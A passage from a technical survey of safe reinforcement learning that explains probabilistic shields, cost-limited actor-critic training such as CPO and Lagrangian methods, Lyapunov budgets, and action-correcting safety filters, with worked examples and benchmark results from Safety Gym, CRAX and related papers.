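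Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one, so their program approaches one step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the generator's proposed choices. It adds each choice to the permitted list if the worst policy the enlarged list allows would still meet the bound. The order matters, because a useless choice early in the log can use up risk needed to permit a valuable one later.

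The program can also do this while the generator runs, starting without a log. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and, if the check succeeds, allows it from the next episode on. Allowing the choice immediately would break the guarantee. In the lift example, a shield that did this would approve the fatal route in whichever wing the robot happened to reach, and a reckless policy would fail every time.

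### What the shields achieved in simulation

The experiments covered the slippery corridor, a battery-powered device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone delivery tasks. Heck and colleagues compared their constructed shields with a zero-risk shield and with a variant of the relative test that uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. The table below shows results for a program that ignores safety, with the bound set at 20%. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the program's choices that the shield allowed.

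| Environment | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Difference test | Built during operation | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

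The difference test exceeded the risk bound in two of the four environments, where it blocked nothing. In the large drone task it allowed more choices than the constructed shields at a lower risk, but a designer could not have relied on that in advance. The constructed shields stayed within the bound in all four environments and allowed far more choices than the zero-risk shield in three. Their advantage over the zero-risk shield was much smaller at strict bounds. In the small drone task with a bound of 1%, the shield built from a log allowed 22% of choices, against 21% for the zero-risk shield.

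A more cautious program showed the theorem's practical effect. In the small drone task, it had a 1.4% chance of failure without a shield, far below the 20% bound, but the shield built from a log still blocked about 14% of its choices.

These shields need little computing time or memory. In environments with up to 87,000 states, they handled at least 700 decisions per second and added less than 500 megabytes of memory use. But the guarantee applies to each episode separately and assumes that the model's transition probabilities are exactly right. With a 20% bound on the probability of failure, a learner that trains for 1,000 episodes may fail in 200 of them on average without violating the guarantee.

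### Asking the generator to divide the risk in advance

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a shield that keeps the probability of failure within the bound and still allows every safe policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the shield receives more information. Along with each action, the generator outputs a risk budget for every possible next state. The shield checks that the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, does not exceed the current budget. It also rejects any state's budget that is below the lowest risk achievable from that state.

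In the lift example, the starting budget is 0.5. Before the lift moves, the generator might assign a budget of 1 to the east wing and 0 to the west, which averages 0.5. It may then take the fatal route in the east but not in the west. It could instead reverse the two budgets, but it cannot assign 1 to both wings. The shield's decision no longer depends on a guess about what the policy would do in the other wing, because the generator has already set that wing's budget. Setting budgets makes learning harder, because the generator must choose them as well as actions. In the experiments, a simple heuristic helped to choose the budgets.

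### When nobody knows the probabilities

The calculations so far have used known transition probabilities. Designers seldom know these probabilities, and estimates from data can understate the risk. If a robot takes a step 100 times without slipping, the best single estimate of the risk of slipping is zero, but the true risk could be several percent.

*Robust Shielding* therefore estimates a range for each probability and computes a shield that keeps the bound for every combination of values within the ranges. When an event has not occurred in *N* samples, the upper end of its range is

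1 − (τ/2)^(1/*N*),

where τ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. For 100 samples and τ = 5%, this gives 3.6%. But a model contains many probabilities, and all the ranges have to be right at once. With 1,000 of them and an overall confidence of 95%, τ falls to 0.005% for each. The upper end is then about 10% after 100 samples and 0.11% after 10,000.

Even many samples can't prove that an event never happens, so the method needs either a list of the possible transitions or an assumed minimum probability for every possible transition.

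The confidence level and the failure bound describe separate risks. If the bound is 1% and the confidence is 95%, there is up to a 5% chance that the ranges are wrong, in which case the bound is no longer guaranteed. Counting both risks, the chance of failure in a given run could be almost 6%. In the example with 1,000 probabilities, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 37% more samples for the same upper limit.

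The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the bound. With somewhat more data, the robust shields met it but the agent earned less reward, and with the most data its reward came close to what it earned under a shield with the true probabilities. With small samples, the agent often earned more under a shield based on single best estimates, but that shield frequently broke the bound. The researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time and averaged over three training runs, so the evidence for any exact level of safety comes from the proof.

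The samples came from a simulator before the learner began training. The guarantee starts with the learner's first action in training, so it doesn't cover collecting the samples. Sampling every action in every state includes taking the actions that the shield will later forbid. This is harmless in a simulator, but the guarantee then applies to a real robot only if the simulator has the same probabilities as the real world. If engineers collected the samples on the robot itself, no shield would protect it or the people nearby during the sampling.

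*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this gap. Its shield is active from the beginning, while the program is still estimating the probabilities from the learner's own experience. The designers must supply the list of possible transitions and decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose an action has an estimated risk of between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. Blocking the action is safer at first, but the learner may then never gather the data that would show it to be harmless. Permitting it provides the data but risks harm. The shield also ignores risk that the learner has already taken, so risk can still accumulate.

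### Training runs in MiniGridSafe

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares training with and without a shield in MiniGridSafe, a set of simulated grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. The shield's model contains the exact transition probabilities.

In one world, the learner had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava, and on each slippery tile it had a 10% chance of sliding in the direction of the slope. The researchers trained it without a shield and with shields whose risk thresholds were 1% and 0.1% per action, averaging five runs for each. With either shield, the learner reached a high reward early and seldom fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

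The threshold applies to each action separately, so it does not bound the risk of a whole run, and neither does the relative test of Jansen and colleagues.

The other world contained an opponent on a fixed patrol. The threshold was zero, and the model allowed the opponent to make the worst possible moves, much as in the game behind the water-tank shield. The shielded learner soon reached the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded learner never found a good way to avoid the opponent, so its reward stayed low and the number of captures rose steadily.

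## Actor-critic training with a cost limit

Unlike a shield, training under a cost limit works without a model of the environment or even a list of its possible transitions. The constraining module, which doesn't block actions, is the part of the training algorithm that estimates the cost and sets how heavily it counts against the reward.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained MDP adds a cost function *c* and a limit *d* to an ordinary MDP. The cost is often 1 for every step on which something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Each policy π then has two expected totals, one for reward and one for cost:

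```
J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]
J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]
```

E stands for the average over the runs the policy might produce, and γ is the discount factor. The task is to find the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ *d*. A designer can set several costs, each with its own limit. Benchmarks usually add up the undiscounted cost over an episode, which is one run from start to reset.

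If the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a linear programme can solve this problem exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this method, in which the unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. They also note that the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a fast route earns 10 and costs 100, a slow route earns 5 and costs nothing, and the limit on average cost is 25. A policy that always takes the same route must take the slow one to stay within the limit, so it earns 5. The best permitted policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time. It earns 6.25 on average at an average cost of 25, but one run in four costs 100, which is four times the limit.

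### Two critics and a price

Larger problems require learning from experience. An actor-critic method trains the generator, called the actor, alongside two critics, one for reward and one for cost. (Some designs also let the cost critic veto actions at run time, but here it only guides training.) A number called the Lagrange multiplier, written λ, combines the two totals:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − *d*).

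For a fixed λ, increasing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward *r* − λ*c*. The multiplier λ is therefore the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed how hard it is to choose the penalty weight on costs in advance. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle, with a cost for leaving a safe strip. With a fixed weight of 1, the robot incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

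The Lagrangian method finds the price during training. After each batch of experience, the algorithm measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − *d*)),

where α is a step size. The price rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, but never drops under zero.

### Why violations come before the correction

Suppose λ starts at 0, the limit is 25 and the step size is 0.01. The first batch has an average cost of 65. The new multiplier is

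0 + 0.01 × (65 − 25) = 0.4.

Until this point, the generator has trained on reward alone, and every unsafe step in the batch has already happened. The new multiplier, a penalty of 0.4 per unsafe step, may also be too low. If each unsafe step gives the robot 2 units of reward, it still gains by taking them. With the cost stuck at 65, the multiplier needs five updates to reach 2. In the experiment with the four-legged robot, one batch contained 100,000 steps, or about 200 full episodes, so the robot would complete about 1,000 episodes far above the limit before the penalty matched the gain.

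The multiplier also falls slowly. If the average cost drops to 20, the multiplier falls by only 0.05 per update, and even a cost of zero lowers it by 0.25. The policy may be too cautious until the multiplier has fallen far enough that the cost climbs again.

A high starting multiplier is an imperfect solution to the first problem. When Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on their simplest robot, the cost stayed within the limit, but the reward could be substantially lower. They also argue that the effect can fade, because the multiplier falls while the robot is too unskilled to exceed the limit. A newly learned skill can then raise the cost faster than the multiplier can adjust. With the ordinary starting value of 0, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost spiked.

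A common refinement sets the multiplier with a PID controller, a method from control engineering that uses the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the latest change. The basic method uses only the accumulated excess, so a sudden rise in cost has a smaller immediate effect on the multiplier. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, still saw oscillations with the PID method, so they replaced the accumulated excess with a weighted average. Both versions respond to cost that the learner has already incurred. In theory, the Lagrangian method guarantees a policy within the limit only once training has converged.

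### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the cost limit throughout training. Before each update, CPO predicts how the update will change the cost. It also calculates a new multiplier each time instead of adjusting the old one.

The prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(*s*, *a*), which is the extra cost expected from taking action *a* in state *s* instead of following the current policy there. CPO estimates the cost of a new policy as

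J_C(current policy) + (average of A_C) / (1 − γ).

The average uses the actions the new policy would choose in the states the current policy visits. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the estimate is reliable only for small policy changes. CPO therefore searches only a "trust region" around the current policy, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and current policies, averaged over states, is at most a step bound δ. This divergence is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.

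Even this restricted search is too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies it again. Let *x* be the change in the parameters. CPO solves

```
maximise    g·x
subject to  (J_C − d) + b·x ≤ 0
            ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ
```

The vectors *g* and *b* contain the rates at which the reward and the cost change with each parameter, and the matrix *H* measures how quickly the policy moves away from the current one. The second line is the linearised cost constraint. If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 20, the update may add up to 5 units of predicted cost, but if the current cost is 28, it must remove at least 3.

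If the current cost is 65, perhaps no step inside the trust region can remove 40 units. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. In either case, the program then shortens the step if it appears, from the sampled data, to break the original constraint. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) instead takes the best step for reward first and then moves to the closest policy that satisfies the cost constraint.

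### How much the bound on cost guarantees

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far the cost can overshoot after one update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the worst-case cost advantage. It is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. Take a discount factor of 0.99, a step bound of 0.01 and an ε of 0.1. The overshoot term is then

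0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

If the cost at each time step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. The theorem's limit of *d* + 140 is above that maximum, so it rules out nothing. The paper's experiments used the same step bound with a discount factor of 0.995. With ε still at 0.1, the overshoot term rises to about 563, while the maximum possible total rises to only 200.

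The bound is informative only for tiny updates. To limit the overshoot to 1 unit in the first example, the step bound must be about 0.0000005, roughly 20,000 times smaller than 0.01. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that never breaks the limit if the first policy respects it, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice. The weaker theorem also assumes an exact solution to the trust-region problem, which CPO only approximates.

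The experimental results were much better than the bound. The researchers trained a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in circles inside a safe area. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO stayed approximately within the limit in every task, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often exceeded it or became too cautious. In most tasks, CPO had an extra safety margin. A learned model predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO added that chance to the cost. Without the margin, CPO still stayed close to the limit.

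### A cost budget for every state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, take another approach to safety during training. They replace the single limit on total cost with a condition in every state. A Lyapunov function L assigns each state a budget for the cost still to come. The budget of the starting state must not exceed *d*, and in every state *s* the policy must satisfy

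*c*(*s*) + γ · (average budget of the next state) ≤ L(*s*).

Suppose, ignoring the discount, that the robot has a budget of 25 and is in a state that costs 1. The budgets of the possible next states may then average at most 24. Any policy that meets this condition in every state also meets the limit on the total cost.

The algorithm computes the budgets from a policy that already respects the limit. Each state's budget is the cost that this policy is expected to incur from there, plus a share of whatever the limit leaves unused. The next policy must stay within these budgets, and the algorithm then uses it to compute new ones. The budgets resemble the risk budgets in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but there a shield checks the budgets against a model before an action takes effect.

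Chow and colleagues enforce the condition either by adjusting the policy's parameters or by adding a final network layer that corrects the policy's actions. In their tests, which included indoor navigation with a real Fetch robot, the method balanced performance and cost better than CPO and the Lagrangian method. They also show that CPO without its final line search is a special case of the version that adjusts parameters.

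The guarantee holds only if the initial policy is already within the limit, and it doesn't cover errors in the learned estimates of the budgets. To address such errors, the algorithm includes a safeguard update that lowers the cost, much like CPO's recovery step. The budgets also limit only expected cost, so a policy can satisfy all of them and still have some runs with very high cost.

### What an average of 25 allows

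Suppose one in 40 episodes has an unsafe event on each of its 1,000 steps, for a cost of 1,000, and the rest have zero cost. The average cost is 1,000 / 40 = 25, so the policy meets a limit of 25. A test of 20 independent episodes would have about a 60% chance of including no unsafe episodes and showing an average cost of zero.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated driving task. It tested PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the Lagrangian method with a popular training algorithm called PPO, in six training runs with a cost limit of 25. Over 20 test episodes per run, the average cost across all runs was 24.2, just within the limit, but 17% of episodes had a cost above 25 and 8% had a cost above 100. The averages for individual runs ranged from 3.1 to 45.4, and three of the six were above the limit.

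*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested the same method on the same task with 200 episodes per run. The average cost was 36.1, with 20.8% of episodes above 25 and 13.2% above 100. In the small test, warnings from a vision-language model, which interprets images, had also appeared to reduce the share of episodes above 100 from 8% to 5%. In the larger test, the share was 13.2% without warnings and 12.7% with them, and the researchers found no detectable improvement. When a few episodes account for most of the cost, checking whether a policy meets its average limit takes many episodes.

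One response is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%, instead of the average cost of all episodes. This measure is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In the example above, the worst 5% of 40 episodes are two episodes with costs of 1,000 and 0, so the CVaR is 500. A CVaR limit of 25 would allow an episode costing 1,000 at most once in 800 episodes instead of once in 40. *TRC* (2023) uses a trust-region method to train under a CVaR limit.

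Tail limits have their own drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on two simulated navigation tasks, WCSAC, which limits CVaR, violated the constraint about as rarely as their own method but earned much less reward. A tail estimate also uses less of the data, since the worst 5% of a batch of 200 episodes is only ten episodes.

A designer could instead set the limit on average cost to zero, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) did for its comparison methods. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. However, the measured cost can then never fall below the limit, so the basic Lagrangian update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. The learner may also still have to commit violations to find out which actions have zero cost.

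### Results on Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing these methods, including 18 environments with constraints. A simulated robot, which can be a point-like robot, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo, moves to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. Depending on the task, it must avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects called gremlins. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the layout changes every episode.

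*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) compared five algorithms on all 18 environments, with three training runs in each. PPO and TRPO ignore cost. CPO builds on TRPO, a trust-region algorithm. The table shows averages relative to PPO, which scores 1 on every measure. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy exceeded the cost limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

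| Method | Final reward | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost of the final policy but lost at least two-thirds of the reward. During training, they still incurred about a quarter of the cost of an algorithm with no safety constraint. Some of that cost was within the limit, but it still came from unsafe steps.

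CPO earned much more reward but removed less than half of the excess cost. This surprised Ray and colleagues, one of whom had led the development of CPO. Zhang and colleagues later found that CPO also exceeded a cost limit of 25 on two Safety Gym navigation tasks. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures because its bound is so loose. The good results in the original paper evidently depended on the tasks.

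### Newer benchmarks

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes Safety Gymnasium as the modern successor to Safety Gym. Its tasks include navigation and running below a speed limit, and its usual cost limit is 25 per episode. *SGPC* (2026) also tests methods in Safety Gymnasium with stricter limits of 15 and 5.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a much faster benchmark that runs on graphics processors. Its eight tasks include pushing a block past hazards, crouching under a low ceiling and walking with certain legs off the ground, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers trained each method for 500 million steps, usually in ten runs, and called a method safe on a task if its average cost was below 25. The table covers six of the eight methods and shows the share of tasks on which each was safe. The last column shows how many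 of the 24 combinations of task and level each method won, meaning it had the highest reward among the safe methods.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
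| P3O, with a growing penalty | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit most reliably but usually earned less reward than the best safe method. The fixed penalty worked on most of the easy tasks and failed on most of the hard ones, which supports adjusting the penalty during training. PPO ignores cost but still met the limit on two of the eight easiest tasks, so meeting the limit on those tasks is weak evidence that a method works.

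The rankings by reward are less certain. Changing one general training setting, which limits the size of each policy update, raised the reward of three methods on the block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that with three training runs, the margin of error of a method's score on one task was about 40% of the score. The Safety Gym comparison used three runs per environment, although its averages over 18 environments are more reliable than the result for any single environment.

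Most of these tests gave the learner measurements such as speed and distance to obstacles. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods camera images instead, none of the methods learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, rewards fell and the cost limit became harder to meet.

### Where an average limit is the right promise

An average limit suits costs that are minor individually and matter mainly in total. A warehouse operator may accept some scuffed boxes per thousand deliveries, or some battery wear per month. It makes little difference whether the scuffs are spread evenly or happen on one bad day, and the operator makes enough deliveries for the average to be meaningful. Reducing the damage below an acceptable level brings little further benefit, so a limit expresses the operator's aim more directly than a penalty does. Training should take place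 in a simulator, or somewhere the extra violations are acceptable.

A limit on average cost is poorly suited to cases where a single event is unacceptable. Ray and colleagues write that robots should never injure people while exploring, and they give "do not physically strike a human" as an example of a cost function that could apply to many tasks. An average limit above zero would allow the robot to strike people occasionally. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where exceeding the maximum torque even once may cause irreversible damage. The torque limit therefore has to hold at every step, and designers often use a safety filter to enforce it.

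## Correcting an action by the smallest safe change

A filter that enforces a torque limit at every step can correct the generator's proposal instead of discarding it. If the proposed torque on one joint is too high, the filter can lower it just enough to meet the limit and leave the other joints alone. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built such a filter, which they call a safety layer, from a simple model learned from data. They had in mind systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits while the generator is still learning.

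### A linear model of the safety signal

A safety signal is a measurable quantity with an upper limit, such as a temperature. The safety layer predicts its next value as

next signal ≈ *c* + *g*·*a*.

Here *c* is the current signal, *a* is the action, written as a list of numbers, and *g* is a list of slopes. Each slope is how much the predicted signal rises when one component of the action increases by 1. A small neural network calculates the slopes from the current state, so they can differ between states, but in any one state the prediction is linear in the action.

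To train this network, Dalal and colleagues took random actions in each simulated system for 1,000 episodes and recorded the signal before and after every step. They fitted the slopes to these records before the generator began to learn. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough, and no engineer had to write a model of the system.

When the generator proposes an action *â*, the layer looks for the nearest action that keeps every predicted signal within its limit *C*:

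```
minimise    ½‖a − â‖²
subject to  cᵢ + gᵢ·a ≤ Cᵢ   for every safety signal i
```

This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints. It has a simple solution if at most one constraint is active, meaning that only one limit forces a change:

```
λ = max(0, (c + g·â − C) / (g·g))
a = â − λg
```

The numerator is the amount by which the predicted signal exceeds its limit. If it is zero or negative, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves the action against the slopes until the prediction equals the limit. With several signals, it calculates λ for each and applies the correction with the largest λ. Dalal and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a single active constraint for a robot among obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest.

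Suppose the current signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, the slopes are (0.5, 0) and the generator proposes (1, 0.2). The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. Then λ = 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2, and the corrected action is

(1, 0.2) − 1.2 × (0.5, 0) = (0.4, 0.2).

The predicted signal is now exactly 1. The second component stays at 0.2 because it has no effect on the signal.

If the true first slope is 0.8, the corrected action raises the signal to 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.12 and breaks the rule, even though the layer solved its optimisation problem correctly. A stricter limit inside the layer can compensate for this error. With a limit of 0.925, the layer would reduce the first component to 0.25, and the true signal would reach 1. But choosing that margin requires knowing how wrong the slopes can be. The paper proves that the formula solves the quadratic programme when a solution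 exists and at most one constraint is active, but it doesn't prove that the true signal stays below its limit.

The linear model also omits momentum. It predicts that an action of zero leaves the signal unchanged, but a spaceship drifting towards a wall keeps moving with its engines off. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the next step cannot ensure safety in every system, because some actions have long-term effects. They rely on a margin and on systems where correcting one or a few steps is enough.

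### Tests of the safety layer

The tests covered four simulated tasks. In two of them, the generator set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it controlled the engines of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. The layer began correcting when the ball came within 0.1 units of the edge of its region, or when the spaceship came within 0.05 units of a wall. The ball's region and the spaceship's corridor were both 1 unit wide.

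The generator learned with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. After each training episode, the researchers ran an evaluation episode and counted violations. They counted none in any of the ten training runs for each task with the safety layer, but many episodes without it ended in a violation. A penalty for coming near the boundary didn't eliminate violations at any of the six distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the generator with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could find it.

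The count doesn't include the 1,000 random episodes used to fit the slopes. Those ran without the layer and ended when time ran out or the system crossed a limit. On a real machine, something else would have to prevent damage during these episodes, and Dalal and colleagues point to the conservative backup controllers that many industrial systems already have.

Keeping one random action for a whole episode during data collection, instead of drawing a new one at every step, made the fitted slopes predict the signal more accurately but made the safety layer perform worse. Data for a safety filter has to cover the situations that the generator will create, and a low average prediction error doesn't show that it does.

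### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe set. It is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In its discrete-time form, the filter permits an action only if

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · *h*(current state),

where the designer picks η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2, the system may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin at each step. A margin of 1 can fall to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, but never below zero. With η = 1, the next state only has to be inside the safe set.

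The function is valid only if every state in the safe set has at least one action that satisfies the condition. For the robot from the first section, which approaches a stationary person and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, the distance to the person alone fails this test. The distance minus the braking distance works:

*h* = gap − *v*²/4.

At 1.8 metres per second and 1 metre from the person, *h* is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Speeding up for one step would bring the robot to 2 metres per second with 0.81 metres left, so *h* would be −0.19 and the filter would block the action. Full braking leaves *h* unchanged, because the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the robot always has a permitted action. Holding its speed for one step would reduce *h* to 0.01. A filter with η = 1 permits this, while one with η = 0.2 requires *h* to be at least 0.152 and makes the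 robot brake earlier than necessary.

### Adding a learned model of uncertainty

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined barrier functions with reinforcement learning for systems whose behaviour engineers know only roughly. They write the next state as

*f*(*s*) + *G*(*s*)*a* + *d*(*s*).

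The first two terms are the engineers' model, and *d* is everything it leaves out, such as friction. A statistical method called a Gaussian process learns *d* from the differences between predicted and observed states. For each state, it gives an estimate of *d*, the mean μ, and a standard deviation σ that measures the estimate's uncertainty. The filter assumes that the true value lies within *k* standard deviations of the mean, and it permits an action only if the barrier condition holds for the worst value in this range.

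Suppose the current margin is 1 and η is 0.2, so the next margin must be at least 0.8. The best estimate for the proposed action is 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With *k* = 2, the worst case is 0.75, so the filter corrects the action even though the best estimate is acceptable. If more data reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the worst case becomes 0.81 and the same action passes. Dalal's layer doesn't account for this uncertainty, so it would treat a guess based on little data the same as a well-supported estimate.

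A quadratic programme again finds the smallest correction to the generator's proposal. To keep the constraints linear, Cheng and colleagues use only barrier functions that are linear in the state. This excludes the braking formula above, though a designer can combine several linear functions. Their full algorithm also adds earlier corrections to the generator's later proposals, which changes how the generator learns.

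Cheng and colleagues prove that if the programme can meet the barrier condition everywhere in the safe set, the system stays inside the set with probability 1 − δ, whatever the learning algorithm. Here δ is the chance that the uncertainty range is wrong. They give 95% confidence at *k* = 2 as an example, but that figure applies to the range at a single state. As in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, all the ranges have to be right at once, so the designer needs a *k* large enough for the ranges to hold at every state the system visits.

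The first experiment balanced a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The engineers' model overestimated its mass and length by 40%. The researchers trained two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, with and without the filter. The filtered versions never left the safe region during training and quickly came close to the best solution, while the unfiltered versions left it by a wide margin. In the first filtered episodes, the pendulum leaned near the edge of the region and the filter held it there. By the end of training, the generator's proposals needed no correction.

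In the second experiment, the program controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and tried to save fuel in congested traffic. Its model ignored drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and the simulator added random noise to every car's acceleration. The filter enforced a minimum distance of 2 metres, and neither filtered algorithm ever broke this limit. Without the filter, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, with or without the filter, but its filtered version stayed safe, which supports the claim that safety under the filter doesn't depend on how well the generator learns.

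Both tests took place in simulation with a safe set that the researchers supplied, which Cheng and colleagues call a significant assumption.

### A second policy that edits proposals

The smallest change to an action is not always the one that reduces reward the least. A car might avoid an obstacle with a small change in speed or a larger change in steering, and the steering change might lose less time. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) observes that the ordinary distance between two actions ignores long-term performance. Choosing the safe action with the highest expected reward would solve this in theory, but that optimisation problem is usually much harder.

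Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, replaced the optimisation problem with a second neural network. In their system, SEditor, the generator proposes an action *â*, and an editor policy outputs a change Δ*a*. The executed action is *â* + 2Δ*a*, clipped to the permitted range. The factor of 2 lets the editor override any proposal. For example, if actions lie between −1 and 1, a change of −1 turns a proposal of 1 into −1.

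The generator trains only to increase reward. The editor trains to reduce expected future cost while losing as little reward as possible. For this, it uses the loss

max(0, *Q*(*s*, *â*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q* is the critic's estimate of future reward. A large edit counts as free if it doesn't lower the expected reward. A Lagrange multiplier weighs cost against this loss. Because the safety critic estimates costs over many steps, the editor can learn to turn a robot away long before a collision becomes unavoidable, which Dalal's one-step model cannot do.

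Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 Safety Gym tasks and two car-racing tasks, with nine training runs each. They allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the rate in the original Safety Gym experiments, and gave the robots more precise distance sensors. They scored each method by dividing its performance by that of SAC, an algorithm that ignores violations, and lowered the score if violations exceeded the target, so that a method with twice the permitted violations kept half its score. SEditor averaged 1.10. A single policy with a network twice the usual size, also trained by the Lagrangian method, averaged 0.67, so extra network capacity does not explain SEditor's higher score. FOCOPS scored 0.11 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.04. On some tasks, SEditor had up to 200 times fewer violations than SAC while completing the task about as often.

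Replacing the reward-based loss with the ordinary distance between actions made little difference in Safety Gym but greatly reduced performance in the racing tasks. An editor that produced a new action, instead of adding a change to the proposal, did clearly worse in Safety Gym.

SEditor has no safety guarantee during training because it has to learn from its own violations. Yu and colleagues state that it can meet its limit only asymptotically. Even late in training, the violation rate sometimes rose above the target. They suggest using the method in simulators or in places where the learner cannot do damage.

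### Filters trained by reinforcement learning in 2026

Several filters from 2026 try to combine the flexibility of learning with the structure of an optimisation problem. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the predictive safety filter, which searches several steps ahead for a sequence of actions that begins close to the proposed action, respects all limits and ends in a known safe set. Engineers normally derive the filter's constraints from a model of the system. Yin and colleagues instead train them by reinforcement learning, penalising violations and unnecessary changes. The filter is still a quadratic programme, with a network that imitates a few steps of a standard solver.

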